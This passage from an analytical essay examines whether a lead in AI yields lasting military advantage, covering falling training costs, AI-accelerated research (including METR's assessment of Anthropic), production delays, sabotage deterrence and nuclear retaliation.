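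A rival can also make up for weaker training by using more computing for each decision. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with a tenth as much computing as another could match it by using about 15 times as much for each move. So a country that is behind could equal the leader on a few important decisions, such as where to hide its submarines, provided the leader does not also use more computing on them.

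Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors. Jones checked that it holds in Hex by playing his programs against a single top opponent, which gave a similar pattern. In war it often fails. For example, software that guides a drone through jamming loses its advantage over an opponent who has switched to fiber-optic cable, however good the software is.

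Returns to planning ability can also come in steps, so a small lead may matter a lot or not at all. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military trap that looks attractive until one thinks enough moves ahead, as can happen when an army rearranges its supplies. If the trap becomes visible only at the sixth move, a planner must see at least six moves ahead to avoid it. Seeing eight is no better than seeing six until somebody sets a deeper trap. Where the steps fall would therefore depend on the opponent's foresight.

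### Cheaper training and the followers

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, and Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this. The access effect lets people with small budgets train models that only the richest developers could afford before. The performance effect lets everyone, including the richest, train a better model for the same money. Abilities therefore spread, but the biggest spenders keep discovering new ones first.

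Pilz and colleagues' examples give a rough idea of the delay. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. If costs keep falling at either rate, a follower reaches the leader's present level after this many months:

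| Follower's budget compared with the leader's | At the image-classifier rate | At the GPT-3 rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | 6 | 7 |
| One-third | 10 | 11 |
| One-tenth | 21 | 24 |
| One-hundredth | 42 | 48 |

The table assumes that everyone learns of better methods at the same time. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, which lengthens the delay. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Theft shortens the delay, and so does publishing a finished model, because the follower then doesn't have to train anything.

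By the time a follower reaches the leader's earlier level, the leader has usually improved further. At a performance ceiling the leader can't improve, so followers close the gap, as in the Hex example. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may still keep its position if customers have built their work around its products. This effect is weaker for armed forces. Allies who buy one country's targeting system will find it costly to switch, but an enemy isn't tied to that system.

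They also argue that a small lead can bring outsized rewards where only beating the opponent counts. A slightly faster stock trader, for example, can take the whole profit from a price difference. The advantage is smaller in Hex, where a player with 10 percent more computing wins only 53 percent of games. If a war consisted of 1,000 separate engagements at those odds, the side with the small lead would have about a 97 percent chance of winning most of them, but it would still lose about 470. The extra 10 percent of computing is therefore worth a great deal if the prize goes to whoever wins the majority, but hardly matters if the aim is to avoid heavy losses.

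### One curve after another

The best argument against AI's military value leveling off is that AI can do research, which starts a new curve as each technology levels off. Propeller fighters, for example, were close to their top speed by 1945, and by then jets were already replacing them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data center. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025), two academics who write about AI and law, imagine such a country working on hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons and millions of self-piloting drones.

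Some of the geniuses would work on AI itself, which could shorten the wait for each new curve. Whether it does depends on two numbers. One is how much each generation of AI speeds up research, and the other is how much harder the next generation is to invent. Starting from a generation that takes 12 months:

| Generation | Research 1.5 times faster, problems 1.2 times harder | Both 1.2 times | Research 1.2 times faster, problems 1.5 times harder |
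|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9.6 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 12 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 12 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 12 | 29.3 |

If research speeds up faster than problems get harder, all later generations would arrive within five years. That can't literally happen, so another limit, such as electricity or factories, would slow progress first. If problems get harder faster than research speeds up, new curves keep arriving, but at longer and longer intervals.

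### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on which column describes the real world. From mid-August to late October, about two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025.

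The figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

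For the past year Anthropic seems to have been in the left-hand column, but one year's average does not show whether it will stay there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this finding, the most important one for the future, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks along with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

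The estimate also covers only Anthropic's models. When METR added other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or the company tunes its models to the tests less than others do. Neither explanation settles whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals.

Most of the data concern tasks with answers a program can check. Models did worse on METR's newer tests of judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next takes this sort of judgment. So does deciding which weapon an enemy will find hardest to counter, which METR's estimate does not measure.

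### Experiments, factories and training

Even the case for rapid acceleration assumes that computing limits progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. Suppose better algorithms and more training computing used to contribute equally. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. In Cotra's simple economic model, the pace of algorithmic improvement varies with the square root of researchers' labor and the square root of computing for experiments. Tripling the pace without more computing for experiments therefore takes nine times the labor. She settles on roughly ten times because ideas have become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report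 about twelve.

In that model, ten times the labor produces only twice the progress. Leaving aside the growing difficulty of ideas, 100 times the labor would raise the pace to about 5.5 times the old one, and 1,000 times would raise it to about 16. These returns diminish but have no ceiling, though they would have one if researchers could do nothing without an experiment to run.

A July analysis by METR (2026) suggests how a ceiling could arise. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before, and the data fit two explanations. In the first, AI had made coding at least 23 times faster but extra code had become much less valuable, so researchers moved their time to the tasks that were slowing them down. In the second, AI had sped up coding far less and the extra code was very useful. If the first is right, making coding even faster would add little.

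A new weapon also has to be built in quantity, and people have to be trained to use it. Suppose the leading country's research produces a new generation of some weapon every six months, its rival's every twelve, and both countries need four years for production and training. Four years after the leader's research speeds up, the leader is four generations ahead in the laboratory but level with its rival in the field. After that, its lead in the field grows by one generation a year. Slow production and training delay the advantage without removing it, and they give the rival four years to copy the design, steal it or prepare a defense.

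Armed forces are slow to adopt new tools they already have. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well institutions absorb it, and compared the problem to offering a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) centers its strategy on absorption. It describes the competition with China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy and government, and criticizes planning for a sprint to one breakthrough.

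Such delays matter least for military software. An update to a drone's guidance or a new way into an enemy's network can go into use within days, so a side that wanted to profit from a short lead would start with software.

### Can a lead become permanent?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the usual argument for racing China assumes some AI technology could give a superpower such a lead. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the related belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) will win a permanent advantage. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

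In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare the advantage of a country that alone had superintelligence to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. They conclude that rivals would sabotage the country's AI projects before it got that far, by hacking them or, if necessary, bombing the data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

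Whether a rival would attack depends on how suddenly the advantage appears. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that is permanently behind and must choose between sabotage and waiting. Suppose sabotage would do the rival 20 units of harm, counting retaliation. If AI improves the leader's position gradually and falling behind does the rival 10 units of harm, it waits. If there is a 30 percent chance of a sudden breakthrough that would do it 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 30 and the rival attacks. The threat of sabotage is thus most credible when AI gains are abrupt, the case that worries Hendrycks and his co-authors.

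But the rival also has to see the breakthrough coming. Nuclear retaliation can wait until the missiles have landed, but sabotage has to happen before the leader has finished. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute's essay, nothing similar is likely to reveal a superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic support this. If the pace of progress can double without faster growth in computing, a rival that watches data centers from space would miss the change.

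Goldstein and Salib argue that if AGI cannot disarm a nuclear power, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world, because no lead would make it safe to attack a country that can still retaliate. They doubt that AGI could easily disarm one, since nuclear weapons are simple, widely scattered and not connected to the internet.

They also suggest that a cornered country could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to explode it there, causing a nuclear winter without needing missiles. This threat looks weaker than they suggest, because the soot in a nuclear winter comes mainly from burning cities and a remote site has little to burn. The fallout could still be terrible.

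Goldstein and Salib expect the country with AGI to win wars that do not threaten a nuclear power's survival. America's nuclear arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and it might not stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If the United States lost the AI race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. Goldstein and Salib probably overrate how reliably the stronger side wins such wars. The United States had an enormous advantage over Iran in 2026, in AI and in almost everything else, but the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed.

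### A race with no finish line

Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes that the contest has one finish line and one victor, and Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) observes that victories in the nuclear and space races did not last long. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years. A Lawfare article argues that AI will spread even faster than past weapons because digital technology is easy to copy, and that a temporary lead will bring only minimal rewards. It adds that the only lasting way to win would be to use the lead to disable the competitor for good.

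Even if rivals can copy the leader, the rewards of leading need not be minimal. Suppose a rival is ten months behind and, at each level of capability, gets the same help from AI as the leader did. It then stays ten months behind. But if progress has doubled in speed, those ten months contain twenty months' worth of progress at the old rate, so the same delay can give the leader twice the advantage in what it can do. If the leader keeps its methods secret and the rival never speeds up, the delay grows as well.

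A temporary lead is most dangerous if its holder can do something irreversible with it. Pimpale estimated that a country with a large enough lead would need two to five years to build the means to disarm a nuclear rival. By the table of falling costs, a follower with a third of the leader's budget is less than a year behind, and one with a tenth is about two years behind. The lead over the stronger follower would therefore run out before the leader could build those means, unless the leader kept pulling away. A follower could also avoid being disarmed without catching up, as long as it kept enough of its missiles hidden. So those who see no finish line rely as much as Goldstein and Salib do on nuclear forces surviving.

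### An amount that is enough

For people who expect a decisive lead, no amount of AI is enough until it brings victory, and nobody knows how much that would take. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives a country a reason to stop at the point where its rivals would not tolerate more, but AI's value may be rising fastest at that point. A country following this advice would want enough AI to stay close to its rivals and to interfere with their AI, and it would need more for both whenever a rival's AI improved.

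No amount of AI capability is sufficient in a race with no end point, but such a race is more forgiving. If leads fade within a year or two, a country that falls slightly behind can recover, and it need not match a rival's every purchase. This is less true of software weapons, which a rival can use at once, and it becomes less true as progress speeds up.

Only Goldstein and Salib's argument implies an amount of AI that is enough for a specific purpose. A nuclear power has enough AI for its own survival when no rival can find and destroy so many of its weapons that it could no longer retaliate. It can reach that point without leading in AI, partly by hiding its weapons better. The amount it needs depends on how well its rivals' AI can search for those weapons, so its government would have to reassess that amount every few years. Goldstein and Salib's argument sets no limit on how much AI is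 useful for influencing other countries' wars.
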